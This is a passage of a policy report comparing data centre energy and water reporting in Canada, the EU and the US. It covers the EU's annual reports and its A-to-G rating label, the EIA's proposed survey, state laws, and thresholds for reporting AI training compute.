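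The thresholds would also make a national total misleading. A new 8 MW data centre on a local network would fall below Alberta's planned 10 MW threshold, but it would need a minister's authorisation in Quebec and enter Ontario's proposed rate class. A 60 MW site would count in all three provinces but would be too small for Alberta's levy. Adding Alberta's levy filings to Ontario's billing records would combine only the largest sites in Alberta with nearly all new sites in Ontario.

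The provinces also measure and classify sites differently. Alberta's 75 MW threshold refers to maximum demand, while its planned 10 MW threshold refers to electrical capacity. Alberta's legal definition of a data centre includes cryptocurrency mining, which Quebec's rules treat separately. Utilities have meter readings for the sites they supply, so they could produce comparable electricity totals if the provinces agreed on one definition and minimum size. Data on water use and on-site generation would still have to be collected separately.

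## The European Union's energy and water reports

The European Union (EU) has the common reporting form that Canada's provinces lack. Since 2024, operators of all but the smallest data centres in its 27 member states have had to report their energy and water use every year, using the same definitions. In the first round, only about a third of the EU's data centres reported, and many of those gave implausible figures. Germany, which has a stricter national law, did much better than the rest.

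### Who has to report

Article 12 of the Energy Efficiency Directive, a 2023 law, requires member states to make data centre owners and operators publish information about their sites. Because it is a directive, each country has to impose this duty through its own laws. The details are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), which applies directly in every member state.

Operators must report if their site's computing equipment has an installed power demand of at least 500 kilowatts (kW). Installed demand is the sum of the nominal demand of all the servers, storage and network equipment in the building, so empty space doesn't count. An operator that can't calculate this sum may use the largest computing load the building can power and cool, but must state which figure it used. The threshold is a tenth of Quebec's 5 MW and a twentieth of the 10 MW that Alberta plans under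 Bill 42.

The firm that runs the building files the report, even if its customers own the servers. On a campus with several data centres, the operator of each one files separately. Customers have no reporting duty, but a colocation operator can set up an anonymous system to collect their figures. In the first two rounds, colocation operators that lacked data on their customers' servers could report on part of the floor area and state how much they covered.

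Reports are due by 15 May each year and cover the previous calendar year. The first reports, covering 2023, were due by 15 September 2024. Operators file through their country's own reporting scheme if it has one, and otherwise enter their figures directly in a European database. The Commission can see every site's figures, and each government can see those for its own territory. The public can see only national and EU totals and averages, and this restriction remains contentious.

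The regulation sets no penalty for failing to report, which leaves enforcement to the member states.

### What the form asks for

| Subject | Main fields |
|---|---|
| Identity | Name, owner, operator, municipality, type of data centre, opening date |
| Size | Installed computing power, total floor area, computer room floor area |
| Energy | Total energy, energy used by computing equipment, energy from backup generators |
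| Water | Total water taken in, drinking water taken in |
| Heat and cooling | Waste heat reused and its temperature, air temperature setting, refrigerants, local climate |
| Renewable energy | Total, split into on-site generation, purchase contracts and certificates |
| Grid support | Whether the site helps to stabilise the grid, and battery capacity offered for this |
| Computing | Server performance and storage capacity |
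| Data traffic | Bandwidth and data volumes, in and out |

Operators measure total energy at every supply to the site, including on-site sources such as backup generators. They must also keep records of their measuring points and devices for at least ten years, so an inspector could trace how they arrived at a figure.

The water field is less compatible with the ISO standard described earlier. The EU form counts all the water a site takes in, while the ISO standard subtracts the water it returns. A site that takes in 100 litres and returns 60 would report 100 on the EU form but 40 under the ISO standard. Canada would have to choose between the two definitions if it wanted to copy the EU form and cite the ISO standard.

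The server performance field is the form's closest equivalent to compute reporting, but it works badly for AI. Operators add up their servers' scores on a standard benchmark, and a study for the Commission suggested that this measure was poorly defined and did not work for servers built around GPUs. The form has no fields for training runs or customers' identities. The EU AI Act deals separately with developers of large models.

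### One site worked through the formulas

The Commission calculates four ratios from each report. Two are PUE and WUE. The others measure how much waste heat a site puts to use and how much renewable energy it can claim:

Energy reuse factor (ERF) = waste heat reused outside the site ÷ total energy used by the site

Renewable energy factor (REF) = renewable energy ÷ total energy used by the site

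Renewable energy includes power from the operator's own panels or turbines and power bought under contract from a particular producer. It also includes guarantees of origin, which are certificates that a producer generated a certain amount of renewable electricity. An operator can buy the certificates separately from the power its site uses.

The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), a study by the consultancy EY and two research institutes, gives average figures for German sites in the first round of reporting. The table shows these averages as if they came from one data centre.

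| Ratio | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PUE | 14,085 MWh in total ÷ 10,485 MWh for computing | 1.34 |
| WUE | 5,754 cubic metres of water ÷ 10,485 MWh for computing | 0.55 litres per kWh |
| ERF | 122 MWh of heat reused ÷ 14,085 MWh in total | 0.009, or 0.9% |
| REF | 12,398 MWh of renewable energy ÷ 14,085 MWh in total | 0.88, or 88% |

Most of the 88% renewable energy factor comes from certificates, which account for 12,108 of the 12,398 megawatt-hours counted as renewable. Without them, the factor would fall to about 2%. The form has a separate entry for each source, so a government can see this breakdown, which the ratio alone doesn't show.

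The average German site had 2.9 MW of computing equipment installed. That equipment used 10,485 megawatt-hours over the year, equivalent to a constant draw of about 1.2 MW, or 41% of the installed figure. A regulator who estimated the equipment's electricity use by multiplying installed power by the hours in a year would have arrived at almost two and a half times the actual amount.

### How much of the industry reported

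In the first round, 770 data centres in 21 member states reported, or 35% of the 2,199 that EY and its partners estimate the EU had. No country could say exactly how many it had, so the estimate relies partly on Data Center Map, a private directory that the Canada Energy Regulator also credits.

The 35% does not measure compliance, because both the 770 sites and the estimated total of 2,199 include some that are too small to have to report. The study lists only 608 of the 770 as above 500 kW, and it could not establish how many sites the law covered. A Canadian regulator would have the same problem unless it had a complete list of data centres, with their sizes, before the first deadline.

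Energy and computing capacity are better measures of coverage, because one large site can use as much power as hundreds of small ones. Each estimate below is the study's average per site multiplied by the number of sites that gave a valid figure. EU electricity use in 2024 comes from Agence Europe, and total capacity in 2025 from a Reuters report in The Irish Times.

| Measure | First round (data for 2023) | EU total | Share |
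|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | 770 | About 2,199 | 35% |
| Energy | About 15 TWh | 68 TWh in 2024 | 22% |
| Computing capacity, as reported | About 12.3 GW | 12 GW in 2025 | Over 100% |
| Computing capacity, re-estimated from energy use | About 3.2 GW | 12 GW in 2025 | 27% |

The reported capacity can't be right, because a third of the sites would together have had more capacity than the whole EU had two years later. The average site reportedly had 17 MW of computing equipment, but its computers drew only about 1.8 MW on average. Some operators may have entered watts in a field meant for kilowatts. The last row is instead calculated by assuming that equipment across the EU drew 41% of its installed power, as in Germany.

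The first round therefore probably covered about a quarter of the industry. The true share may have been somewhat higher, because the industry was smaller in 2023 than in the years used for comparison.

Dividing the average site's total energy by its computing energy gives a PUE of about 1.28, which gives large sites more weight. The same calculation with medians gives 1.48, which suggests that smaller sites are less efficient.

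Water use was even more uneven. Sites took in an average of 21,214 cubic metres a year, but half of those that gave a figure took in 647 or less. A few large users, or a few errors, could account for much of a country's total, so a missing report from a large user would leave the total much further off than one from a typical site.

Coverage was poor in some countries where data centres are important. Data centres used 22% of Ireland's power in 2024, but only 18 of the estimated 123 Irish sites reported. Sweden had 7 reports for an estimated 103 sites. Cyprus, Czechia, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia had none, and Estonia supplied ranges that the study could not use.

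Confidentiality concerns also compromised the 2025 round, according to the Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026). For 2026, Mereu's *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole* (2026) cites an unnamed Commission official who told reporters that only half of the 770 data centres required to report had done so. This suggests that compliance is still poor, but it doesn't give a dependable rate, because 770 is the number that reported in the first round, some of them voluntarily.

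### Errors in the reports

EY and its partners checked whether the figures from the first round were plausible. They divided each site's annual energy use by its installed power to get the number of hours it would have run at full load. The results for 183 sites were potentially unreliable, typically below 50 hours or above 8,760, the number of hours in a year. They also compared power with floor area and found sites reporting almost no equipment in large rooms. The PUE was missing or unrealistic for 94 sites.

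The study judged 76.8% of the sites reliable overall. This seems generous, since only 68.7% passed the full-load test alone.

Nearly everyone supplied total energy and computing energy, but about a quarter of the entries for waste heat temperature were missing or invalid. The reported average for backup generators was 193 MWh a year, which people interviewed for the study considered far from reality. At the average site's computing load, that would mean more than four days a year on generators.

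Part of the trouble came from technical problems with the form and the website, especially when operators tried to upload data for many sites at once. Colocation sites, which made up 54% of those that reported, present a more lasting problem. Landlords may not have figures for their customers' servers, and their contracts may forbid them to share the figures they do have. Requiring landlords to report doesn't solve this unless customers also have to give them the data.

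Many of the errors would be easy to prevent. EY's team was preparing automatic checks that would warn operators as they entered an implausible number. If Canada built such checks into its form from the start, an operator that confused watts with kilowatts could correct the mistake before it distorted the national total. The checks would not catch a figure that was plausible but false.

The Uptime Institute has also criticised the reporting process and the required formats. Its criticism deserves some weight because the institute works closely with operators, though many of them would benefit from a simpler form.

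### Germany and the Netherlands

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act, passed in 2023, requires data centres to report from 300 kW, rather than the EU's 500 kW, and established a national register for the reports. In the first round, 335 of the 770 sites that reported were in Germany. An estimated 73% of Germany's sites reported, compared with 25% in the rest of the EU.

The lower threshold explains part of this, because it brought in small sites that would not have to report elsewhere. But even among German sites above 500 kW, 262 reported, or 57% of the estimated total. The act as passed also allows fines of up to €100,000, depending on the duty breached. The effect of the fines is hard to separate from that of the register or of German companies' familiarity with the law. France reached 50%, so a country could do fairly well without the German act.

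German operators must also meet targets. According to the study for the European Commission, sites that opened before July 2026 must reach a PUE of 1.5 by July 2027 and 1.3 by July 2030. The average site above would meet the 2027 target but miss the 2030 one. Sites that open from July 2026 must reuse 10% of their energy as heat, or 20% if they open from July 2028. The average site reused 0.9%. These targets give officials a reason to read the reports and operators a reason to measure carefully, but they also make it more tempting to report a flattering figure.

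The Netherlands was the first member state to publish its data, and it did so more transparently than any other, according to the Uptime Institute. The publication exposed persistent problems with data quality. One of them, which the study for the Commission had already found, was that many Dutch operators had left out their installed computing power. Of the 85 Dutch sites that reported in the first round, 31 do not appear in any size category.

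Publishing the data may embarrass a government at first, but it lets outsiders find errors that officials have missed or not corrected. If a country published only an average PUE, years could pass before anyone noticed that a third of its operators had skipped a basic question.

### The rating label

The Commission plans to turn the reports into public labels like those on refrigerators. Each data centre would get two grades from A to G, one for energy and one for water. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), a draft from March 2026, set these limits:

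| Grade | PUE | WUE (litres per kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Up to 1.15 | Up to 0.1 |
| B | Up to 1.25 | Up to 0.2 |
| C | Up to 1.35 | Up to 0.4 |
| D | Up to 1.5 | Up to 0.6 |
| E | Up to 1.7 | Up to 0.8 |
| F | Up to 1.9 | Up to 1.0 |
| G | Above 1.9 | Above 1.0 |

The average German site would get a C for energy and, if it used only fresh water, a D for water. The 100 MW example site from earlier in the report would get a B for energy. For water, it would get a G if it used 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, the older industry average, but a B if it used a tenth as much.

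The label would also give the site's name, operator, location and renewable energy sources, and show whether the site supports the grid and whether it is ready to supply waste heat. The European database would generate the first labels by 15 August 2027 and renew them each year. Operators would have to provide the label to anyone who asked.

The label would provide the first EU-wide information on named sites, but not the amount of energy or water they use. Under the March draft, everything not shown on the label would stay confidential, according to the law firm Philip Lee. The label would give a site's size only as a category, and the largest category starts at 10 MW. A town could learn that its data centre was "very large" and had a C for water, but not whether it was a 12 MW site or a 500 MW site that used more than 40 times as much water.

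The Commission published a revised draft on 2 July, after a delay caused partly by disagreement over how to treat nuclear power. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the grade limits stayed the same. The draft mainly changed the figures behind them and what the label would show about clean energy.

| Subject | March draft | July draft |
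|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Not recognised | Shown separately as low-emission energy |
| Certificates: timing | Matched to the site's use in 15-minute periods, where such certificates exist | No matching for the basic figure; a separate figure for new power plants requires it |
| Certificates: location | Same electricity price zone as the site | A connected price zone is enough for the basic figure |
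| Computing energy | Usually measured where backup power enters the computing system | Measured at the server rack |
| First review | By 31 March 2029 | By 31 December 2028 |

Measuring computing energy at the rack should worsen PUE, although Linklaters expects it to improve, because electricity lost on the way to the rack would no longer count as computing energy. If 2% were lost there, the average German site's PUE would rise from 1.34 to 1.37 and its grade would fall from C to D, even though nothing in the building had changed. A Canadian rule would have to specify the measuring point before anyone could compare sites fairly.

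Both drafts also count only fresh water in the water ratio, whereas the 2024 regulation counts all the water a site takes in. Sites cooled with seawater could get better grades as a result. The formula in the March text mistakenly divided cubic metres by kilowatt-hours, which would have made every ratio a thousand times too small and given practically every site an A. Linklaters gives the limits in litres, which is clearly what the Commission meant.

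The European Commission adopted the scheme on 21 September 2026 and published it as *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026). The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then had two months to examine it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). It can enter into force only after that scrutiny.

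### Criticisms of the label

The Uptime Institute's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) says most operators could accept a simple label, but objects that the label ignores the efficiency of the computing equipment. This is the weakness of PUE described at the start of the report, and the grades make it worse. If the 100 MW example site installed more efficient servers, its PUE would rise from 1.25 to 1.31, which would lower its energy grade from B to C.

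The Commission could add a measure of computing efficiency when it reviews the scheme, but that will be difficult as long as the server performance field doesn't work for GPUs. Until then, publishing each site's total energy use beside its grade would at least show that the new servers had saved electricity.

CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, has other objections, which Peters (2026) presents in *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*. The association considers it unfair to grade sites in Finland and southern Spain on the same scale, since cooling takes more energy in a hot climate. The Commission plans to publish an explanation of how PUE varies with climate, but this won't change a site's grade. The objection is reasonable if investors use the label to compare sites in different countries, but much weaker if a town uses it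 to compare two sites in the same region.

CCIA Europe also argues that operators may improve their water grade by switching to cooling that uses more electricity. Two separate grades make that trade-off visible, whereas a single combined score would hide it. CCIA Europe warns more broadly that the scheme could push investment out of the EU, but it gives no figures. The Irish Times reports that EU capacity should grow from 12 GW in 2025 to 28 GW by 2030. That forecast doesn't isolate the effect of reporting, but it gives little support to the idea that annual reporting keeps data centres away.

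Environmental critics are more concerned about certificates. Mereu points out that a site running on fossil power at night could still appear green if it bought enough certificates over the year. The German figures suggest this is a serious problem, because almost all the renewable energy that sites reported came from certificates. The stricter indicator for new power plants would help readers who notice it, but it doesn't replace the basic one.

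### Minimum standards and the Cloud and AI Development Act

The Commission also wants to set minimum standards, and is consulting on them until 14 December 2026. According to Mereu, existing data centres would need a PUE below 1.5 by 2030. New ones would need a design PUE below 1.3 and an actual PUE below 1.4 within three years of opening. Data centres could use no more than 0.4 litres of water per kilowatt-hour by 2030, and all their energy would have to be renewable. Mereu expects the standards to become binding in the second quarter of 2027, but ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026), an article from an EU agency, says the Commission plans to propose them then.

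Errors in the reports would matter more under standards like these. An operator that misreports PUE today distorts an average, but under a binding limit the same mistake could let an inefficient site pass or make a compliant one fail. Linklaters says the review of the label may consider auditing part of the data.

The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which aims to expand Europe's cloud and AI capacity, seems likely to affect reporting mainly through its use of the label. Philip Lee and Linklaters both expect the Act to use the label's ratings to assess data centres' sustainability, and neither mentions a separate duty to report energy and water use. Operators might then take more care over their annual reports, since a poor rating could affect more than their reputation.

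The EU is also considering a voluntary approach like Canada's. In November, Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* (2026) reported on a leaked draft of a voluntary agreement to speed up data centre construction. The Commission hopes to triple capacity within five to seven years. European operators that sign the agreement would still have to file their annual energy and water reports, while Canada's signatories have no equivalent legal duty.

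## The United States' national survey and state laws

The US federal government is preparing a data centre survey that would produce national statistics rather than grade individual sites as the EU does. A law signed in December 2026 will require electricity utilities to report their sales to data centres separately. A few states have passed their own disclosure laws, while governors in other states have vetoed such bills.

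### The 2026 pilots

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US Energy Department's statistical agency, has no comprehensive measurements of data centres' energy use. Even the national estimate by Smith and colleagues, which the Energy Department funded, relied on data from three private firms: Omdia, S&P Global and the International Data Corporation.

*Information is Power* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, argues that grid operators who are unsure about future demand have to plan conservatively, which can raise consumers' bills. It also points out that estimates of the energy used by one request to a language model range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours, depending on the method. Reports from data centres would help more with forecasting demand than with estimating energy per request, because a site's electricity use doesn't show how many requests it answered.

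The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) launched three pilot studies on 25 March 2026. It identified 196 companies with data centres in Texas, Washington state, and Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. According to EIA (2026), companies in Texas and Washington state would fill in a web survey, while those in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC would give interviews in person. The questions covered energy sources, electricity consumption, site characteristics, servers and cooling.

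EIA could ask each company about only one data centre, and no company had to answer. The pilots could therefore show which questions operators found difficult, but they could not produce a reliable total even for the three regions. EIA told Senator Elizabeth Warren in April that it was running the pilots under a general clearance for small studies, which requires responses to be voluntary. It did not intend this limit to apply to the national survey. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reported that no published results could be found as of late November, so it is not yet clear what EIA learned from the pilots.

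Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had asked the Energy Information Administration (EIA) for a mandatory annual survey. Their letter, published by Warren's office, cited the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974, which lets the agency require data from major energy users. After EIA replied that it planned a mandatory survey, the senators welcomed the decision in a press release from Warren's office, *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026). The headline was premature because EIA had not yet proposed a form.

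### The proposed annual survey

On 27 November 2026, EIA proposed a national survey, the Data Center Energy Consumption Survey (Form EIA-872), which would cover data centres whose computing equipment has a design capacity of at least 1 MW. EIA plans to run it in 2027, with questions about the previous year. It is accepting comments until 26 January.

Voltgrid News gives the main figures from the notice:

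| Item | EIA's estimate |
|---|---|
| Respondents, each filing once a year | 1,400 |
| Total time | 12,200 hours a year |
| Time per response | About 8.7 hours |
| Total cost at $94.94 an hour | $1,158,268 a year |
| Cost per response | About $827 |

These costs are tiny for an industry that spends billions of dollars on a single large campus. But they are averages, and an operator that has to install meters or collect figures from tenants could spend much more in its first year.

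The notice says the survey covers "energy consumption and energy-related physical and operational characteristics" but doesn't list the questions. The pilots suggest what the questions might be. Neither the notice's description nor the list of pilot topics mentions water volumes, so the survey may not help a town worried about its water supply.

EIA's definition of a data centre covers whole buildings and clearly separated areas within them, including their cooling and backup power, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. A campus whose buildings share power and cooling also counts, so an operator would not be able to avoid the survey by dividing a site into many small buildings. The definition could also lead to several reports from one address, such as the Front Street building in Toronto, if each bank of servers there were large enough.

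EIA's 1 MW threshold would apply to the equipment a site is designed to hold, while the EU's 500 kW threshold normally applies to the equipment an operator has installed. A new building designed for 2 MW of computing equipment, with only 400 kW of servers in its first year, would have to report in the United States but probably not in the EU. Design capacity is easier to check from building plans and changes less from year to year, so it is a better basis for a list of who must file. However, it is a poor guide to electricity use, since the building may be mostly empty.

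### Whether companies would have to answer

The notice doesn't state whether the survey would be mandatory, according to Voltgrid News. EIA's April letter suggests that it will be, and the 1974 act lets the agency make it mandatory. Under that act, companies that ignore a mandatory survey can face civil penalties.

The Energy Information Administration (EIA) can't enforce Form EIA-872 until the Office of Management and Budget approves it under the Paperwork Reduction Act. That act protects people from penalties for ignoring a federal form that lacks a valid approval number, and Form EIA-872 doesn't have one yet. The planned 2027 start therefore depends on how soon the review is finished.

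A voluntary survey would probably be much less useful than a compulsory one. Even under the EU's compulsory scheme, only about a third of data centres reported in the first year. Operators with poor efficiency or secretive customers would have the most reason to ignore a voluntary form, and leaving them out would make the industry look better than it is.

EIA would publish only totals. The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018 lets agencies use data collected under it only for statistical purposes. EIA could not pass a site's answers to a regulator that wanted to fine the operator, and an official who deliberately disclosed them could go to prison. This gives companies less reason to withhold or distort their figures. But neither residents nor the state officials who regulate the local data centre's utility would see how much energy the centre used.

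The survey is part of EIA's wider replacement of surveys it ran every few years with annual ones. In May 2026 the agency also proposed an annual energy survey of manufacturers. Annual data matter more for data centres than for most industries, because a survey run every four years could miss most of a building boom.

### What Congress passed in December

Utilities already know how much electricity they sell to each customer. They report their sales to EIA every year on Form EIA-861, one of ten surveys that EIA (2025) uses to track the electricity industry. The form divides sales among broad groups such as homes, commercial customers and industry, so it combines a data centre's purchases with those of shops and offices.

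The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act now requires EIA to revise Form EIA-861 to cover sites with large computing loads, according to 商傳媒. Utilities would have to report separately the electricity they sell to data centres (Edwards, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, 2026). The Senate passed the bill by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November. The House approved it by 249 to 176 on 1 December (Boudreaux, *Federal bill boosting energy grid, data center buildout heads to Trump's desk*, 2026). President Trump signed it two days later (The White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*, 2026), but EIA still has to revise the form.

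The reporting duty is a small part of an act whose main purpose is to speed up construction. *Congress Approves Bipartisan Energy Permitting Bill, Sends Measure to Trump* (Patel, 2026) describes the act as an overhaul of federal permits for energy and infrastructure, with new deadlines for decisions. The act also directs federal regulators to make large data centres pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. Congress apparently did not expect the reporting duty to drive investment away.

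Collecting data from utilities is practical because there are fewer of them than data centres, they have billing meters, and they gain little by understating a customer's consumption. But their sales figures leave out electricity that a data centre generates for itself. If the 100 MW example site, which uses 701 GWh a year, generated 200 GWh of that with its own gas turbines, its utility would report sales of 501 GWh. A site with no grid connection would not appear in the figures at all.

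The operator survey could fill this gap if it asks about on-site generation, as the pilots' questions on energy sources suggest it will. EIA could then compare the operators' figures with the utilities'. If operators reported much less grid electricity in total than utilities had sold them, the agency would know that some operators had not filed or had made mistakes.

Form EIA-861 could also reveal more about individual sites than the new survey, because EIA publishes the form's results for each utility. If a rural utility served only one data centre, the utility's "data centre" line would show how much electricity that site bought. EIA will have to decide whether to publish such figures.

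### The register of large customers

PJM runs the electricity grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC, including Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, has approved a proposal that requires utilities to report customers of 50 MW or more for a register of large loads, according to 商傳媒. The register is for grid planning, so it covers big factories as well as data centres.

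A register can help separate real projects from speculative ones if officials keep it up to date. In an October 2026 filing on PJM, the Energy Department argued that continuously tracking whether a project opens, shrinks, is delayed or is cancelled would help assign the cost of new power plants to the customers responsible for them (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). Alberta's list of applications shows each project's current stage. It would be more useful to planners if it also compared the power developers requested five years earlier with the amount they went on to use.

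The 50 MW threshold may become common. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes reliability standards for the grid, has proposed standards for computing loads of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kilovolts or more. Its standards apply in much of Canada once provincial authorities adopt them, so some Canadian operators may eventually have to meet the proposed ones.

| Federal measure | Who reports | Sites covered | Main data | Status in early December 2026 |
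|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form EIA-872 | Data centre operators | 1 MW or more of computing design capacity | Energy use and site characteristics | Proposed |
| Form EIA-861 | Utilities | Depends on the revised form | Electricity sold to data centres | Change required by law |
| PJM register | Utilities | Customers of 50 MW or more | Large customers' demand | Approved by FERC |

All three are forms of facility reporting. US measures on AI training runs and cloud customers are separate.

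### State laws

States regulate retail electricity sales, most water use and the siting of data centres, so they can ask for information that federal statisticians don't. New Jersey enacted a facility reporting law in August 2026. Data centres have to report every six months, twice as often as in the EU, but the law doesn't require anyone to audit the reports. It also contains an exemption, so the reports may not give a complete total for the state.

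Reporting twice a year gives officials earlier warning of rapid growth, but half-year totals are of limited help in water planning. Suppose a site uses 100 million litres of water for cooling, spread evenly from June to September. Reports for calendar half-years would show 25 million litres in the first half and 75 million in the second. A water authority could not tell from these figures that the site needed 25 million litres in August. An annual report with monthly figures would be more useful, and the operator would have to file only once a year.

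Even without audits, New Jersey could cheaply catch basic errors like those in the EU's first reports by comparing reports with utility bills.

Texas took a different approach in 2025 with Senate Bill 6, which covers projects not yet connected to the grid. Developers seeking 75 MW or more must tell the utility whether they are pursuing a similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead them to change, delay or withdraw this one. They must also disclose their backup generators and pay at least $100,000 for an initial study. These rules address the problem of one project appearing in several queues, but only within Texas, so a developer doesn't have to disclose an application in Oklahoma.

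California's legislature passed AB 93, which would have required data centres to give their water suppliers an estimate of expected use and later report actual use, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. He was reluctant to impose rigid reporting requirements without understanding their full effect on businesses and their customers. That concern better supports starting with a short form or a pilot, as the EIA did, than collecting nothing, which would leave the state with no better information when the next bill reached the governor.

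In 2025, Glenn Youngkin, then governor of Virginia, vetoed a bill on assessing large sites before local governments approved them. He objected that it would limit local discretion and create red tape. That objection has some force when a state tells councils how to judge a project, but much less when a state only asks an operating site for its meter readings, because councils can still decide as they like.

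### What Canada could copy

Like Canada, the United States divides power over electricity between two levels of government, yet state-regulated utilities have reported to a federal statistical agency for decades. Congress has broader power over commerce than Canada's Parliament, which limits the legal comparison, but Ottawa could copy the statistical part of the American system under its own power over statistics.

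Canada's quickest step would be to copy the change to Form EIA-861. Statistics Canada already runs an annual survey of electricity supply, and it could ask utilities to report sales to data centres on a separate line. In provinces such as Quebec and Manitoba, where one public utility serves nearly everyone, that utility's response would cover almost all grid-powered sites. Alberta would be more complicated because customers can choose among competing retailers. The companies that own the local wires may be better placed to report there.

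Ottawa would still need an operator survey to cover on-site generation and water. At EIA's estimate of 8.7 hours per response, the 309 sites that The Logic counted would together spend about 2,700 hours and roughly US$256,000 a year on it. The actual totals could be lower, since some of those sites are only proposals and others may be too small to have to file. Adding water questions would increase them.

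Canada would need to take more care in adopting American size thresholds, because its data centres appear to be smaller on average. Dividing the 40.6 GW of live US capacity by EIA's 1,400 respondents gives an average of 29 MW each. Canada's estimated 1.4 GW, spread over the 239 sites that the Canada Energy Regulator counted, averages about 6 MW each. The comparison is rough, partly because EIA treats some campuses as one site, but it suggests that a register with a 50 MW threshold would miss most of Canada's existing data centres. That threshold would suit the very large projects in Alberta's queue much better. A 1 MW threshold would work for annual statistics in both countries.

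Canada's smaller industry also makes confidentiality harder to protect. If a province had only two operators, each could subtract its own electricity use from the published total and learn the other's. Statistics Canada would have to withhold that total or combine it with those of other provinces, unless the operators agreed to publication. In the United States, EIA can publish a national figure based on 1,400 responses with little risk of revealing any respondent's data.

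Provinces could pass laws like New Jersey's to obtain figures for named sites, but those laws would not show them the requests made in other provinces. A developer could apply for the same 500 MW in Alberta, Saskatchewan and Manitoba without any of them knowing about the other requests. A national register of large requests would let grid operators find the duplicates before they built anything, and each province would still decide which projects to connect.

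## Reporting large training runs and computing clusters

The American forms described so far collect data on electricity use. In 2023 the US government also planned to find out who had enough computing power to train the most advanced AI models, but it dropped the plan before regular reporting began. The European Union, California and South Korea now have laws whose duties depend on how much computation went into a model, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. Nearly all these duties fall on AI developers, and none of the four laws requires data centres to report their chips.

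### The American plan

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect two kinds of report. Companies developing the most capable models would have to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster (a group of linked machines that can work on one task) would have to report its existence, location and total computing power, even if they never trained a model.

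The order set temporary thresholds (Federal Register, 2023). A training run counted if it used more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, were connected by network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could together perform 10²⁰ operations per second.

In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports (Federal Register, 2024). A company would email the bureau each quarter if it had passed either threshold or planned to within six months. The bureau would then send questions, which the company would have to answer within 30 days. Once a company had nothing left to report, it would have to confirm this for seven more quarters, so officials would know it hadn't just forgotten to file.

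The proposal improved the cluster definition in some ways. It no longer required the machines to be in one data centre, so several buildings could count as one cluster, provided the links between them were faster than 300 gigabits per second. It also excluded "sparsity", a hardware shortcut that lets manufacturers advertise higher speeds. But it did not specify the numerical precision at which speed should be measured.

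The bureau expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies, which would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on it. That is an average of at least 333 hours each, about 38 times what the Energy Information Administration expects for its data centre survey. Safety tests and security measures take much longer to describe than electricity use.

The government did collect some information through a mandatory survey, which the bureau sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning the most capable models. The quarterly reports never started. The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

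The public has never learned how many large clusters the companies reported, because the bureau collected the answers under the Defense Production Act, which keeps them confidential. The bureau sent the survey to model developers, so it may also have missed firms that only owned clusters or rented them out. As with the Canadian environmental notices described earlier, a new government could end the reporting without passing a law.

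Federal policy has since become less favourable to state rules. A December 2025 order directs agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Another order, from June 2026, directs agencies to work with companies on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

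### From megawatts to training runs

A rough calculation can show how large a data centre has to be to reach these thresholds. The 100 MW site from earlier in the report can power 80 MW of computing equipment at a PUE of 1.25. Suppose each accelerator draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and network equipment, and performs up to 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the speed of an Nvidia H100 on 16-bit numbers. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume the training run achieves 40% of their maximum speed.

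Accelerators = 80,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 57,000

Useful speed = 57,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP = 10²⁶ ÷ (2.3 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 4.4 million seconds, or 51 days

The site would reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold, in about five days.

Nvidia's newer GB200 chip performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on the same kind of numbers. A rack of 72 draws roughly 130 kilowatts, or 1.8 kilowatts per chip. The site could power fewer of these chips, but they would finish the run in about half the time.

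| 80 MW of computing equipment | H100 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 57,000 | 44,000 |
| Maximum speed, in FLOP per second | 5.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.1 × 10²⁰ |
| Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | 51 days | 26 days |
| Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 days | 2.6 days |
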